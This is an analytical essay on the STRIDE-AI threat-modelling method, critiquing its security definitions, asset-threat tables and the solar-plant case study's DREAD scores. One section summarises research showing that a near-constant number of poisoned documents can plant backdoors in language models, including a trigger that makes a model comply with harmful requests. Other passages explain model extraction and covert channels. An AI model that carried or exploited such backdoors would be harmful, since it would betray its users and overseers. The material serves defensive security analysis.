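The guarantee also depends on what counts as one entry. For VaultGemma, an entry is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. Documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times in the training data, but some appeared up to seven times. If a short document fitted into one sequence and appeared seven times, the guaranteed limit on the ratio would be e^14, or about 1.2 million. That is too high to rule out large leakage, though the real leakage may be far smaller.

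Mauri and Damiani's definition has the same weakness when they extend it to augmented data. If the university makes ten altered copies of each message and one is replaced, the model can still learn the same secret from the other nine. People who send many messages are also less protected than the value of ε suggests. With ε = 0.1 for each message, a student who wrote to the counselling service 30 times has a combined ε of 3, and an observer's 10% suspicion could rise to 69%. To protect the student, the university would have to treat all 30 messages and their altered copies as one entry.

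### Authentic data and authorized poison

Mauri and Damiani define authenticity for a model's output, but they also require it of raw data, which normally doesn't come from a model. The natural extension is to require that raw data verifiably come from its stated source. This needs care with a mail archive, because spammers often forge the sender's address. The filter has to learn from forged messages, so the university can't remove them all as inauthentic. The authenticity requirement applies instead to the record that the mail server received a particular message on a particular day.

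The two researchers also expect authentic outputs to warrant some confidence in their validity, which confuses where an answer came from with whether it is right. A poisoned filter can put a genuine signature on every wrong verdict it produces. It is clearer to use authenticity only for origin and to cover wrong answers under integrity and availability.

In one of their own examples, some companies have reportedly published biased data in the hope that competitors would train models on it. The data comes from the company named as its source and no outsider has altered it, so it passes the tests for authenticity and integrity, although a model trained on it may be useless. Of the six properties, only availability seems to cover the harm.

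The definition of integrity has a similar gap. Mauri and Damiani kept Microsoft's condition about who may change data, reworded as "unauthorized third parties", but dropped the condition that the changes be appropriate. Their phrase "added to" is an improvement, since an attacker can poison a dataset without altering any existing record. But the spammers who misled Gmail used its ordinary reporting button, and the attacker in the SpamBayes experiment only had to send email. Neither was clearly an unauthorized party, so a literal reading of the definition would not count their attacks as integrity violations.

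Availability would cover the SpamBayes attack, which made the filter useless, but not a backdoor planted by an authorized contributor. Access controls can check who submitted a report but not whether it is honest, so arguing that Gmail authorizes its users to give only honest reports would save the definition but help little in practice. Restoring the missing condition is the better remedy. The analyst would then ask which contributions are appropriate as well as who may contribute, and might suggest limiting how many reports each account can make or comparing them with other users' reports.

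### What an authorized query can extract

Authorization, as Mauri and Damiani define it, controls who can submit inputs and receive outputs. They list model extraction as an attack on model parameters, but an attacker can carry it out with a valid account and ordinary queries.

Suppose the university's filter has a weight for each of 10,000 words. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, adds a constant and returns the total as a spam score. A user who knows the word list can submit an empty message to learn the constant, then 10,000 messages of one word each. Subtracting the constant from each score gives that word's weight. After 10,001 authorized queries, all answered correctly, the user has an exact copy of the model.

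Whether this breaches confidentiality depends on how one reads the table's definition. The user saw only inputs and outputs, so it is a breach only on a broad reading that counts outputs exposing the weights. But almost any useful output exposes something about the weights, so that reading would forbid ordinary use as well. The definition of training-set confidentiality doesn't help either, because it covers individual training entries and not the model, and even a filter trained with differential privacy could be copied this way.

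Permission to query a model therefore has to be separate from permission to infer information from its answers. Mauri and Damiani's definition covers only permission to query. The university would also need rules that limit what users can infer, for instance that the filter returns a verdict without a score, or that no account can submit thousands of one-word messages.

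## From failure modes to threats: how STRIDE-AI maps each asset

The six definitions describe a secure dataset or model, but an analyst also needs a way to find how an asset could become insecure. For this, Mauri and Damiani borrow Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which engineers use to look for weaknesses in a product or process. It began in the military and spread to aerospace and other manufacturing, and the nuclear, electronics and car industries now use it too.

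An engineer carrying out an FMEA begins with what a part is for. A bicycle's brake cable, for example, has to pull the pads against the wheel when the rider squeezes the lever. In one failure mode the cable snaps, and in another it sticks, so the brake stays on. The cause might be rust, wear or tampering. If the cable snaps, the effect is that the rider can't stop. The engineer records the failure modes with their causes and effects, then scores them so that the team knows which to deal with first.

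The failure analysis records accidental and deliberate failures in the same way. This suits machine learning, because a wrong label does the same damage to a spam filter whether a careless student or a spammer supplied it. The analyst applies STRIDE only after finding the failures.

### The four steps

Mauri and Damiani set out the procedure as follows:

1. **List functions.** Write down what each asset is supposed to do. Each asset's list should differ from the others in at least one function.
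2. **Link prerequisites.** Note what each function depends on, including functions of other assets. The links form what they call a function network.
3. **Find failure modes.** Identify defects that could impair a function, and add at least one cause or effect for each.
4. **Map failures to threats.** Use a threat modelling method, in this case STRIDE, to decide which threats the failure modes correspond to.

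The rule in the first step helps catch duplicates in the asset list. Trained models and deployed models only narrowly count as separate assets, because a trained model performs its task on test data and a deployed model performs the same task in production.

The university's spam filter illustrates the second step. The weights can only recognise spam if the labels are mostly right, which requires the mail server to attach each click on the "report spam" button to the correct message. A fault in the mail server could therefore show up much later as a bad filter. Mauri and Damiani don't publish a function network for their own 18 assets, so readers have to work out such links for themselves.

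The owners of each asset category list the functions in the first step, "action managers" do the second and third steps, and security analysts do the fourth. The paper doesn't explain who the action managers are, but at the university they might be the engineers who run the training, who know what the labels are for and what has gone wrong before. It would be safer to include the security analysts in the third step as well, because otherwise they join after others have decided which failures are possible.

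To help these people, Mauri and Damiani provide 16 groups of questions. Four concern the asset's functions: its main purpose, what it must and must not do, what happens at its interfaces, and how well it must perform. Seven concern failure modes, including how the asset could fail to do its job or do something unintended, what has gone wrong with it before, and how somebody could abuse it. The last five concern effects on the asset's surroundings, the whole system and the end user, including physical or other harm and breaches of regulations.

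Asking what an asset must not do is particularly useful for security. A stolen model may still work perfectly for its owner, so checking only whether it does its job would not reveal the theft.

The method also needs an architecture diagram. Mauri and Damiani tell users to consult the asset list when identifying functions and the diagram when looking for failure modes. An asset list alone wouldn't show, for instance, that the labels travel over a different connection from the messages.

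### A floor for severity

The team can score each failure mode by how bad its effects would be, and the security analyst scores the threats separately. Mauri and Damiani score threats with DREAD, which averages five ratings from 1 to 10: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They suggest that a threat's score should be no lower than the severity of the failure it causes, to keep the two assessments consistent.

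Suppose the university gives a severity of 8 to the failure "legitimate mail goes to the junk folder", because students could miss exam notices. Two threats could cause it:

| Threat | Five DREAD ratings | Average | Score with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder breaks into the archive and flips labels | 8, 3, 2, 9, 3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| A spammer sends mail padded with words from legitimate messages | 8, 7, 8, 9, 6 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

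The floor prevents low ratings for ease of attack from averaging out a serious consequence. But it also makes the two threats look equally urgent, although the second needs no break-in. Severity in an FMEA measures only consequences, whereas DREAD also counts the difficulty of the attack. A sensible compromise would be to choose which threats deserve attention using the floor, then rank them by their original averages. Mauri and Damiani publish no severity scores for their failure modes, so the rule remains untested in their work.

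### Four parts of the spam filter

**Labelled data.** The university's labelled archive exists to show the learning algorithm which messages are spam. According to Mauri and Damiani, labelled data fail when enough items go missing, enough spurious items get in, or somebody flips enough labels. In their earlier paper, they write that such changes can shift the model's boundary between classes. The threat is tampering when an outsider flips labels, which violates integrity, and spoofing when somebody submits reports in the name of real users, which violates authenticity.

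One cause of failure doesn't map to any threat. Some students report newsletters they once signed up for as spam, and the filter then learns to junk them. An FMEA would record this as a failure mode. But the students are allowed to report messages as spam, so they don't violate integrity as Mauri and Damiani define it, and labelled data have no availability requirement in their table.

The preprocessing program and the data it produces are separate assets. The program should turn defective raw data into better training data, and it fails when errors in its conversion rules produce flawed data. For example, an update to the mail server might rename the field that holds the subject line, causing the program to drop every subject. An attacker could cause the same failure by editing the schema, which describes the fields. Mauri and Damiani mention an attack of this sort, in which the information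 needed for preprocessing goes missing. They require integrity and availability of the program, so the threats are tampering and denial of service.

The pre-processed data have the same two requirements. The example is an image-scaling attack, in which the attacker prepares a picture that looks different when a program scales it to a particular size. A person who checks the original could approve it, even though the model will receive a different picture.

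**Weights.** STRIDE-AI lists weights under "model parameters". They determine the model's outputs and should not reveal the training data or the hyper-parameters. They fail if the resulting model performs poorly. They can also serve as a covert channel, a hidden means of sending information. For example, a doctored spam filter could leak something about each message through the last digit of the message's spam score. Weights require confidentiality, availability and authorization, so the threats are information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The known attack is model extraction.

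The same file can also count as a "trained model", which performs the task on test data. It fails when real inputs differ so much from the training data that performance drops. The affected properties are integrity and availability, and the known attack is replacing a legitimate model file with a poisoned one. Mauri and Damiani consider this attack more likely when the model is in the cloud.

**The deployed model.** This asset computes verdicts in production. It fails if it falls short of the required accuracy, or if somebody doctors it to benefit a third party. It is the only asset with all six properties and therefore all six threats. For the spam filter, these might be:

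- Spoofing: another program answers in the filter's place and passes all mail as legitimate.
- Tampering: an intruder replaces the weights on the server.
- Repudiation: the filter keeps no signed record of its verdicts, so the staff can deny that it junked an exam notice.
- Information disclosure: an outsider finds out through queries that a student's message was in the training set.
- Denial of service: a flood of requests stops the filter from answering.
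- Elevation of privilege: a spammer without an account gets verdicts and uses them to test new spam.

Mauri and Damiani list several attacks on deployed models, including evasion, membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model. They don't say which of the six STRIDE categories each attack belongs to.

In all these cases, identifying the threat from a violated property is automatic, because each property is paired with a threat. Deciding which property a failure violates takes judgement and usually depends on the failure's effects. The published tables give little help with this because they contain little of the "effects" part of FMEA. Mauri and Damiani wanted to illustrate how to find failure modes and set their consequences aside. One set of tables lists each asset's functions and failure modes, and another lists its properties and threats, but nothing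 connects a particular failure to a particular threat.

The STRIDE-AI paper says that its asset-centred approach lets any analyst easily check which properties a given failure violates. A team that recorded every link between failures and properties in its own analysis could do this. Someone using only the published tables can look up only which properties the asset as a whole should have.

### The full mapping

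The table combines the three threat tables that Mauri and Damiani published for data, models and artefacts.

| Asset | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | | | | | ● | |
| Raw data | ● | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Pre-processed data | | ● | | | ● | |
| Labelled data | ● | ● | | | | |
| Augmented data | | ● | | | ● | |
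| Validation data | | ● | | | ● | |
| Held-out test cases | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| Inferences | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Pre-processing algorithms | | ● | | | ● | |
| Hyper-parameters | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Learning algorithms | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| Model parameters | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Trained models | | ● | | | ● | |
| Deployed models | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Model architecture | ● | | | ● | | |
| Hardware design | | | | ● | | |
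| Data and metadata schemas | | | | ● | | |
| Learned data indexes | | ● | | | | |
| **Total** | **5** | **11** | **1** | **9** | **13** | **5** |

Forty-four of the 108 cells are filled. Denial of service is the most common threat, partly because Mauri and Damiani's definition of availability covers useless answers as well as missing ones. Even defective requirements count as a denial-of-service threat, since they can lead to a model nobody can use.

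An analyst who considers only the filled cells has less than half as much work as one who considers every combination, but this helps only if the 64 blank cells are safe to skip. A blank could mean that the threat is irrelevant, that another asset covers it, or that nobody thought of it, and each needs a different response.

Mauri and Damiani leave room for judgement. They write that the expert chooses a set of properties for each asset, and they present the failure modes as possible answers, not a complete list. The table could therefore be a starting point that every team should extend. But when they demonstrate the method, they first decide each asset's category and then read its properties and threats from the corresponding row, so a reader who follows their example will skip the blanks in the table.

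### Threats missing from the rows

Some blanks in the table conflict with what Mauri and Damiani write about the same assets, most clearly for training data. Their definition of training-set confidentiality, which limits what a model reveals about its data, covers labelled, validation and augmented data, but the table doesn't list confidentiality for any of the three.

The deployed model's row includes information disclosure, with membership inference among the known attacks, so it covers this kind of leak when somebody queries the filter. It doesn't cover somebody copying the labelled archive, which contains thousands of people's private messages. The row for raw data includes confidentiality, and labelled data needs it too because labelling the messages doesn't make them less private.

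Lecture slides on STRIDE-AI from Khalifa University, where Damiani works, treat such theft as a threat. Their example is an attacker who eavesdrops on the connection between the sensors and the program that collects their data, and they recommend encrypting the traffic. The table's row for labelled data alone would not prompt an analyst to consider encryption.

#### Availability of labelled data

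The row for labelled data also omits denial of service, although the paper's first example for that row, an append attack, targets availability. The attacker adds random samples until no model trained on the data can produce meaningful results.

The table seems to treat availability inconsistently. It is reasonable to list denial of service under trained models rather than labelled data, because the attacker tampers with the data but the model loses availability, which is defined in terms of a model's outputs. But the table also lists availability for augmented data and validation data, which don't produce outputs either. Augmented data are labelled data with extra examples. If the university added altered copies of its messages to the archive, the archive would gain a denial of service threat and lose its spoofing threat, for no apparent reason.

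#### Eavesdropping on inferences

Inferences have no confidentiality requirement, even though the paper cites eavesdropping on them as a known attack. The omission is defensible because Mauri and Damiani's definition of confidentiality allows a model to expose its input and output, while authorization determines who may receive the output. An eavesdropper therefore violates authorization, and the row for inferences does include elevation of privilege.

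The classification could still mislead people who know STRIDE from ordinary software. They would expect eavesdropping under information disclosure and would think of encryption. Elevation of privilege would make them think of accounts and permissions, which don't stop somebody from reading verdicts as they cross the network. The Khalifa University slides again use the more familiar idea, listing "theft of inference data" through a stolen key.

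#### Altered and stolen weights

An analyst assessing a file of weights needs the rows for both model parameters and trained models, because the first omits tampering and the second omits information disclosure. The split may be deliberate, since model parameters are numerical values that somebody can work out or steal, while a trained model is a working file that somebody can replace. The known attacks listed in the two rows fit this distinction.

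The covert channel fits less neatly, because it is listed as a failure mode of model parameters and an attacker would normally have to alter the weights to create one. Neither row includes spoofing. Mauri and Damiani point out that organisations routinely get trained models from third parties. If the university downloaded one from somebody posing as a reputable supplier, it would need to check the file's origin before deploying it. The deployed model's row has an authenticity requirement, but it applies only once the file is already running.

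Mauri and Damiani have also treated this asset differently in different places. In the 2021 case study, they assigned integrity and non-repudiation to model parameters and hyper-parameters taken together. In the 2022 table, they assigned confidentiality, availability and authorization to each instead.

#### Repudiation and other blanks

Repudiation appears only in the row for deployed models, not in the row for inferences. Mauri and Damiani define non-repudiation as being unable to deny that a model generated its output, which seems to cover both assets, since inferences are the outputs.

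When Mauri and Damiani mapped eight data assets of a solar power company in 2022, they required non-repudiation for three of them: one of the two sets of inferences, the input data, and the combined training and validation data. The general row for raw data requires confidentiality but not integrity, whereas they required integrity for the company's raw data and confidentiality for none of the eight assets. A company may well need a different profile from the general one, but the paper doesn't explain most of these differences, so readers can't tell which are deliberate.

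Four other assets have a function, failure mode or known attack with no matching threat in their row:

| Asset | What Mauri and Damiani describe | Missing threat |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | An attacker stealthily modifies the data to get a desired response from the model | Tampering |
| Pre-processing algorithms | The program should not harvest information about the data | Information disclosure |
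| Hyper-parameters | Somebody tampers with the settings so that the model fits particular training data too closely | Tampering |
| Learned data indexes | The index reveals how the data are distributed, or its performance degrades | Information disclosure and denial of service |

The last row is the hardest to defend. The paper lists two failure modes for learned data indexes but only one threat, tampering. Tampering could cause poor performance, but it doesn't directly match either failure mode. Someone could learn the distribution of the data from an unaltered index.

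Conversely, some of the threats listed for raw data are sensible to worry about but can't have come from the paper's failure modes. Both failure modes for raw data concern samples that don't represent the real world or don't suit the purpose, which is a matter of availability. Yet the row also contains spoofing, information disclosure and elevation of privilege.

The number of filled cells would rise from 44 to 54 with the five threats in the small table and five others: tampering for model parameters, denial of service for labelled data, and information disclosure for the three training and validation datasets. Other analysts might arrive at a different total. To avoid relying on the blanks, a team could go through all 108 combinations once and write a short reason for each threat it rules out. For labelled data, "covered under trained models" would be an acceptable reason to leave out denial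 of service if somebody had checked the trained models row.

### How many bad labels are enough?

Another weakness of the failure mode for labelled data is that it requires "enough" missing, spurious or mislabelled items, but Mauri and Damiani don't say how many. They are more specific about validation data, where changing a single item may be enough, because it could falsely raise the measured error and make the training program stop too early.

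The attack on SpamBayes needed control of 1% of the training messages. If an attacker always needed a fixed share of the data, they would have to supply more bad items as the dataset grew, so a team might conclude that a larger dataset is safer.

That conclusion is wrong for at least some backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At each of the four sizes, they gave some models about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean data. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to try to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document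 began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on that percentage, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

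These documents had no labels, so in STRIDE-AI they would probably count as pre-processed data. Souly and colleagues also poisoned models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning data is closer to the university's labelled archive, because each example pairs a question with the desired answer. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to reply in German when an English question contained the trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to pass an 80% success rate. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

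In another experiment, they fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the success rate, where *n* is the number of training examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

As *β* grows, 0.86^*β* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. The formula predicts that reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so extending this one to much larger datasets would be risky.

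A near-constant number also makes poisoning harder to find by spot checks. Suppose the university replaces its filter with a fine-tuned language model, an attacker needs 90 poisoned messages, and the staff read 100 messages chosen at random. If the archive has 1,000 messages, they will almost certainly come across a poisoned one. If it has 100,000, there is a 91% chance that they will see none. (And they might not recognise one if they did.)

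The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on other assets. In a test with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, the hyper-parameter that controls how strongly each example adjusts the model. They needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the highest setting and 90 at the lowest. Stating the failure condition for labelled data therefore requires knowing how the training program will use them.

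The researchers tested only narrow backdoors, such as gibberish and switching language, and don't know whether more complicated behaviour would need more examples. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, in some cases almost completely. When they gave the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, and a real defender might not know what to correct. The university's original filter, which counts words, could behave quite differently from a language model.

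Mauri and Damiani never defined "a sufficient number" as a percentage, and the phrase could also mean a fixed count. The experiments therefore don't refute their failure mode, but they do show that it is too vague to use without more detail. The university would need at least two entries: one for poisoning that makes the filter worse on all mail, and one for a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. Limiting each outsider to 1% of the archive would give almost no protection against the backdoor, since 1% of 300,000 messages is 3,000. Limiting the absolute number of messages and labels accepted from each source would be more useful, though an attacker with many accounts could get around it.

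Mauri and Damiani expected revisions of this sort. They write that a team can't list every failure mode of a machine learning system at the first attempt and should keep updating the list as it learns more about the system and researchers discover new weaknesses.

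## The solar-plant case study

Mauri and Damiani demonstrate STRIDE-AI on one real system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. The data came from Lightsource, a large European renewable energy company, and the model ran on TOREADOR, an EU-funded data analysis platform. According to the University of Salento's *Project Description*, the TOREADOR project ran from 2016 to 2018 with a budget of €6.3 million and ten partners, including Lightsource. The partners wanted to let companies without data specialists run large analyses, and they tested the platform in four industrial pilots, including this one.

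Lightsource hoped to avoid power cuts by servicing components before they broke, and to reduce waste by directing power more efficiently.

### From sensor to dashboard

The data take the following route:

1. Sensors at a power station send readings to a data logger. This is a card with a network connection and a root of trust, a protected component that other security functions rely on.
2. The logger forwards the readings to a receiver on Lightsource's own computers.
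3. A program called the anonymity agent pre-processes the readings and strips out their metadata. It leaves the metadata in the training data, where they are dummy values.
4. Lightsource streams the result to TOREADOR, which stores it and feeds it to the model for training, validation or prediction.
5. In production, TOREADOR returns the predictions to Lightsource.
6. Employees log in to a dashboard to examine the predictions, and the company uses them to plan maintenance.

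To keep the example small, Mauri and Damiani consider only one type of measuring device, a relay that disconnects a plant from the grid when voltage or frequency goes out of range. The relay reports energy, power, voltage, current, frequency and alarms. A production table stores an hourly snapshot of each plant's output, and separate metadata give its location, owner and dates of operation.

They don't mention labels when they describe the route. They explain later, while discussing an attack, that Lightsource adds labels on its own platform before streaming the training set to TOREADOR. The labels presumably record whether equipment failed.

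### Eight data assets and their profiles

Mauri and Damiani mark the assets on a diagram of this route and give each one a property profile. The table compares their profiles for the eight data assets with those in their general tables.

| Asset | Profile in the case | Profile in the general tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excess raw data | Authenticity, integrity | Authenticity, confidentiality, availability, authorization |
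| 2. Raw data (stream) | Authenticity, integrity | As for asset 1 |
| 3. Raw data (batch) | Authenticity, integrity, authorization | As for asset 1 |
| 4. Training data (stream) | Authenticity, integrity | The same |
| 5. Training and validation data (stream) | Authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation, authorization | Authenticity, integrity, availability (two rows combined) |
| 6. Input data (stream) | Authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation | No row |
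| 7. Inferences (stream) | Authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation, availability | Authenticity, integrity, availability, authorization |
| 8. Inferences (batch) | Authenticity, integrity, availability, authorization | The same |

Seven of the assets have a row in the general tables, but only two, the training data stream and the trained model, have the profile prescribed there. These happen to be the two assets that Mauri and Damiani work through in detail, so someone who read only those examples would think that an asset's profile could simply be looked up in the tables.

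Some of the departures are sensible, such as requiring integrity for the raw data. Raw data and inferences require authorization in batches but not in streams, perhaps because more people can open stored batches, but that would not explain why streamed training and validation data also require it.

It is harder to see why the raw data lose their availability requirement. If a logger stops sending data, the model can't warn anyone about the equipment that logger monitors.

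The missing confidentiality requirement is even stranger, because Lightsource runs an anonymity agent that removes metadata before the data leave the company, evidently to keep the metadata from outsiders. If the agent failed, details of the plants could reach the platform, but none of the eight profiles would prompt an analyst to consider this.

The paper calls its table the complete mapping, but the table omits all model assets, including several marked in the diagram. The 2021 version by Mauri and Damiani had an entry for model parameters and hyper-parameters. They dropped it in 2022, when their general tables gave these assets an entirely different profile, and didn't say which profile they now preferred for the case. The 2021 paper refers readers to an online repository for the full asset list and further documentation.

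The case study also omits much of the method. It includes no lists of functions, no network of prerequisites and no failure modes specific to Lightsource, so it provides little evidence on whether failure analysis helps a team find threats.

### Signed readings, unsigned labels

For each threat, the analyst asks the system's developers how it could happen, then draws a threat tree that breaks the threat into the conditions that must hold for it to succeed.

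The two threats to the training data stream are spoofing and tampering. In the spoofing tree, an attacker poses as Lightsource's platform to the model, or as the model to Lightsource. Mauri and Damiani regard this as a standard weakness of distributed systems. TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, but they point out that an attacker could crack or phish the credentials of Lightsource users who have only a username and password. An attacker posing as the model could also receive the training data, which is another reason to require confidentiality.

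The tampering tree has two branches. An attacker can inject records that didn't come from Lightsource, with random or chosen labels, or can flip the labels on genuine records. Mauri and Damiani delete the first branch because the data loggers sign their readings. They keep the second because Lightsource adds the labels after the loggers have signed.

Suppose a logger signs a reading of 250 volts at 14:00. The equipment fails a few days later, and Lightsource labels the record "failure". An attacker would need the logger's signing key to inject a false reading, but could change the label to "normal" without it, because the signature covers only the reading.

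This is the most useful result of the case study. The signatures are a sound safeguard, but they protect only part of the asset, and a team that wrote down "data poisoning" as the threat and "signed data" as the remedy might have looked no further. The analyst found the gap by splitting tampering into separate attacks and asking who creates each part of a record, and when. The STRIDE categories alone don't reveal it, because labelled data need integrity wherever the labels come from.

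Mauri and Damiani don't propose a remedy. Lightsource could sign each reading together with its label as soon as it adds the label, and TOREADOR could reject any record that failed the signature check. That would stop anyone from flipping labels later, but a dishonest employee or an intruder on the labelling computer could still have the wrong label signed.

Deleting the injection branch also depends on unstated assumptions. Somebody has to check the signatures before training, and the anonymity agent must not alter the signed part of a record, because any change would invalidate the signature. Leaving the dummy metadata in place may help, but the agent does other pre-processing too. A signature also shows only that the logger sent a reading, not that it is correct, so somebody who tampered with a sensor could still get false data into the training set.

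The tree has no branch for deleted records, although the method's list of failure modes for labelled data includes missing items. An attacker who removed the readings that preceded breakdowns could make failures look rarer than they are, and every remaining record would still have a valid signature. If the loggers numbered their readings before signing them, TOREADOR could detect the gaps. Mauri and Damiani call their trees simplified, so they may have left this branch out for brevity.

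### A slowdown classified as tampering

The trained model has two threats, tampering and denial of service, but the paper has a tree only for tampering. In its example, somebody with remote access to the platform switches the model from a graphics processor (GPU) to an ordinary processor. Each prediction then takes twice as long and may be out of date when it arrives.

This looks like denial of service. The weights and predicted values don't change, and the harm comes from the delay. Mauri and Damiani describe their method as mapping the effects of a failure to threats, and the effect here is poor service, although one could argue that the attacker tampered with a setting. The classification matters when a team chooses its defences, because monitoring response times would reveal this attack but checking the model file for changes would not.

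A doubled delay might not do much harm. If the failure predictions use the hourly snapshots, a calculation that takes two seconds instead of one won't affect maintenance. The delay would matter if the calculation already took most of an hour, or if the company used the model to control power flows from moment to moment. The paper doesn't give the normal running time.

The general table lists a more obvious way to tamper with a trained model, replacing its file with a poisoned one, but the case study has no tree or score for that attack.

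### The DREAD scores

Mauri and Damiani score three threats with DREAD, averaging the five ratings for each:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 26 | 5.2 |

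All three threats are rated medium risk. Going by the scores alone, Lightsource should deal with the slowdown first and the label flipping second, which seems the wrong way round. A late prediction is at least noticeable, while a model trained on flipped labels could miss failures without anyone knowing why.

For the two data threats, the paper discusses how much damage the attacks could do and how difficult they would be. It gives no reasons for its ratings of model tampering, the threat with the highest score.

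Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile. The paper states that spoofing can lead to tampering, so spoofing's damage rating should arguably be at least as high as tampering's. Raising it from 5 to 7 would give both data threats a score of 4.4. Tampering with the training data gets a 2 for affected users while tampering with the model gets a 5, even though the same employees rely on the predictions in both cases. With a 5 for affected users, data tampering would score 5.0, almost level with model tampering.

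A single score also has to cover every branch of a tree. Mauri and Damiani write that adding new records takes more effort than flipping existing labels, but data tampering has only one exploitability rating. The difference is even greater if signatures rule out injected records altogether, as assumed in the tree. Scoring each remaining branch separately would be more informative.

A more basic objection to the arithmetic is that DREAD ratings are ordinal, as Venkataraman and Harrison point out in *Prioritization of Threats Using the k/m Algebra*. The ratings only put things in order. A damage rating of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 6 to 7. An average of such numbers has no clear meaning, though a median does. In the solar case, the medians are 4 for data spoofing and 5 for each of the tampering threats,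 so the apparent lead of model tampering disappears.

Venkataraman and Harrison devised a ranking method that doesn't add ratings together and tried it on six threats from a Microsoft security book. The order changed considerably, and one threat fell from fourth place to last. They couldn't establish which order was better.

### How much raters disagree

Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective, and they use it only for a quick preliminary assessment. As evidence, they cite *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts* (Shoufan and Damiani, 2017), in which 20 experts assessed confidentiality, integrity and availability in 45 scenarios involving communication between drones and the ground. Agreement ranged from 13.8% to 20.1%.

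Those percentages are values of Fleiss' kappa, which is 0% when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 100% when they always agree. If two experts would agree a third of the time by chance, a kappa of 20.1% means they actually agree about 47% of the time. Fourteen of the 20 experts tended to favour a particular rating, and the other six agreed with each other more. Using more than ten experts didn't make the results more reliable.

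The experts in this study judged which security properties mattered in each scenario and didn't use DREAD. Their task was closer to choosing a property profile than to scoring threats, so the study gives at least as much reason to doubt the solar case's profiles as its scores.

The evidence on DREAD itself comes mostly from practitioners' experience and small exercises. In 2008, Shostack complained that DREAD added up numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation. *The DREAD Pirates*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reports that raters are inconsistent "especially in the middle", where one person's 6 is another's 7. All three solar scores are in the middle. If one expert rated every aspect of data spoofing a point higher and another rated every aspect of model tampering a point lower, data spoofing would score 5.0 and model tampering 4.2, reversing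 their order.

The same post's objection to discoverability is that the rating can go from 1 to 10 overnight when someone publishes a flaw. A discoverability rating of 10 for data tampering would raise that threat's score from 4.4 to 5.4 and put it first, although the system would not have changed. According to the post, Microsoft repeatedly ended up with two conflicting rankings, one for flaws it found itself and one for flaws that outsiders reported. It switched to bug bars, tables of criteria for classifying flaws.

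*QuantTM* (2024) describes an expert who had trouble choosing exact DREAD ratings and gave ranges instead. Nearly all the threats in that exercise fell into the same category, as they did in the solar case. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025), which applies DREAD to attacks on language models in education, warns that other experts would probably give different scores.

Raters can agree closely under some conditions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) assesses a payment protocol for AI agents with a different scheme, which gives each threat 21 ratings. Eight independent participants practised on two examples and then rated threats that one person had already scored. They matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). Agreeing on a band is easier than agreeing on an exact number, and agreement doesn't prove that the assessment is right. But the exercise shows that a second opinion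 is practical to obtain, and Mauri and Damiani report none for their scores.

### Who checked the analysis

*Big data analytics for dummies*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, names Damiani as the leader of the TOREADOR consortium. He therefore helped to devise STRIDE-AI and then to demonstrate it on a platform whose development he had led, with data from a partner company. This gave the researchers detailed knowledge of the system, which probably helped them notice where the labels came from, so the case can't show whether an outsider would have noticed too.

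The paper refers throughout to what "the expert" does, but it doesn't report that anyone other than its authors carried out the analysis. It also doesn't report how long the work took or what Lightsource's engineers thought of the results. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* confirms that the partners deployed the solar pilot on TOREADOR and that the industrial partners found the platform useful, but they were evaluating the data analysis platform, not the threat model.

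Mauri and Damiani didn't compare their results with those of another method on the same system. They also report no follow-up, such as an attempt to flip labels in a test copy of the training set, a search for incidents, or a change to how Lightsource protected its labels.

The gap in the signatures doesn't need such a check, because a signature made before a label exists can't protect that label. It is still unknown how many flipped labels would spoil the failure predictions, and whether the validation data would reveal the damage before the model went into use.

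## Degrees of control and dependencies between assets

In Mauri and Damiani's table, the row for labelled data has a single mark for tampering. This mark covers both a spammer who reports their own mail as legitimate and an intruder who can rewrite every message and label in the university's archive. An analyst can't tell from the mark how much of the archive an attacker could change, whether they could read it first, or what the changes would do to the filter.

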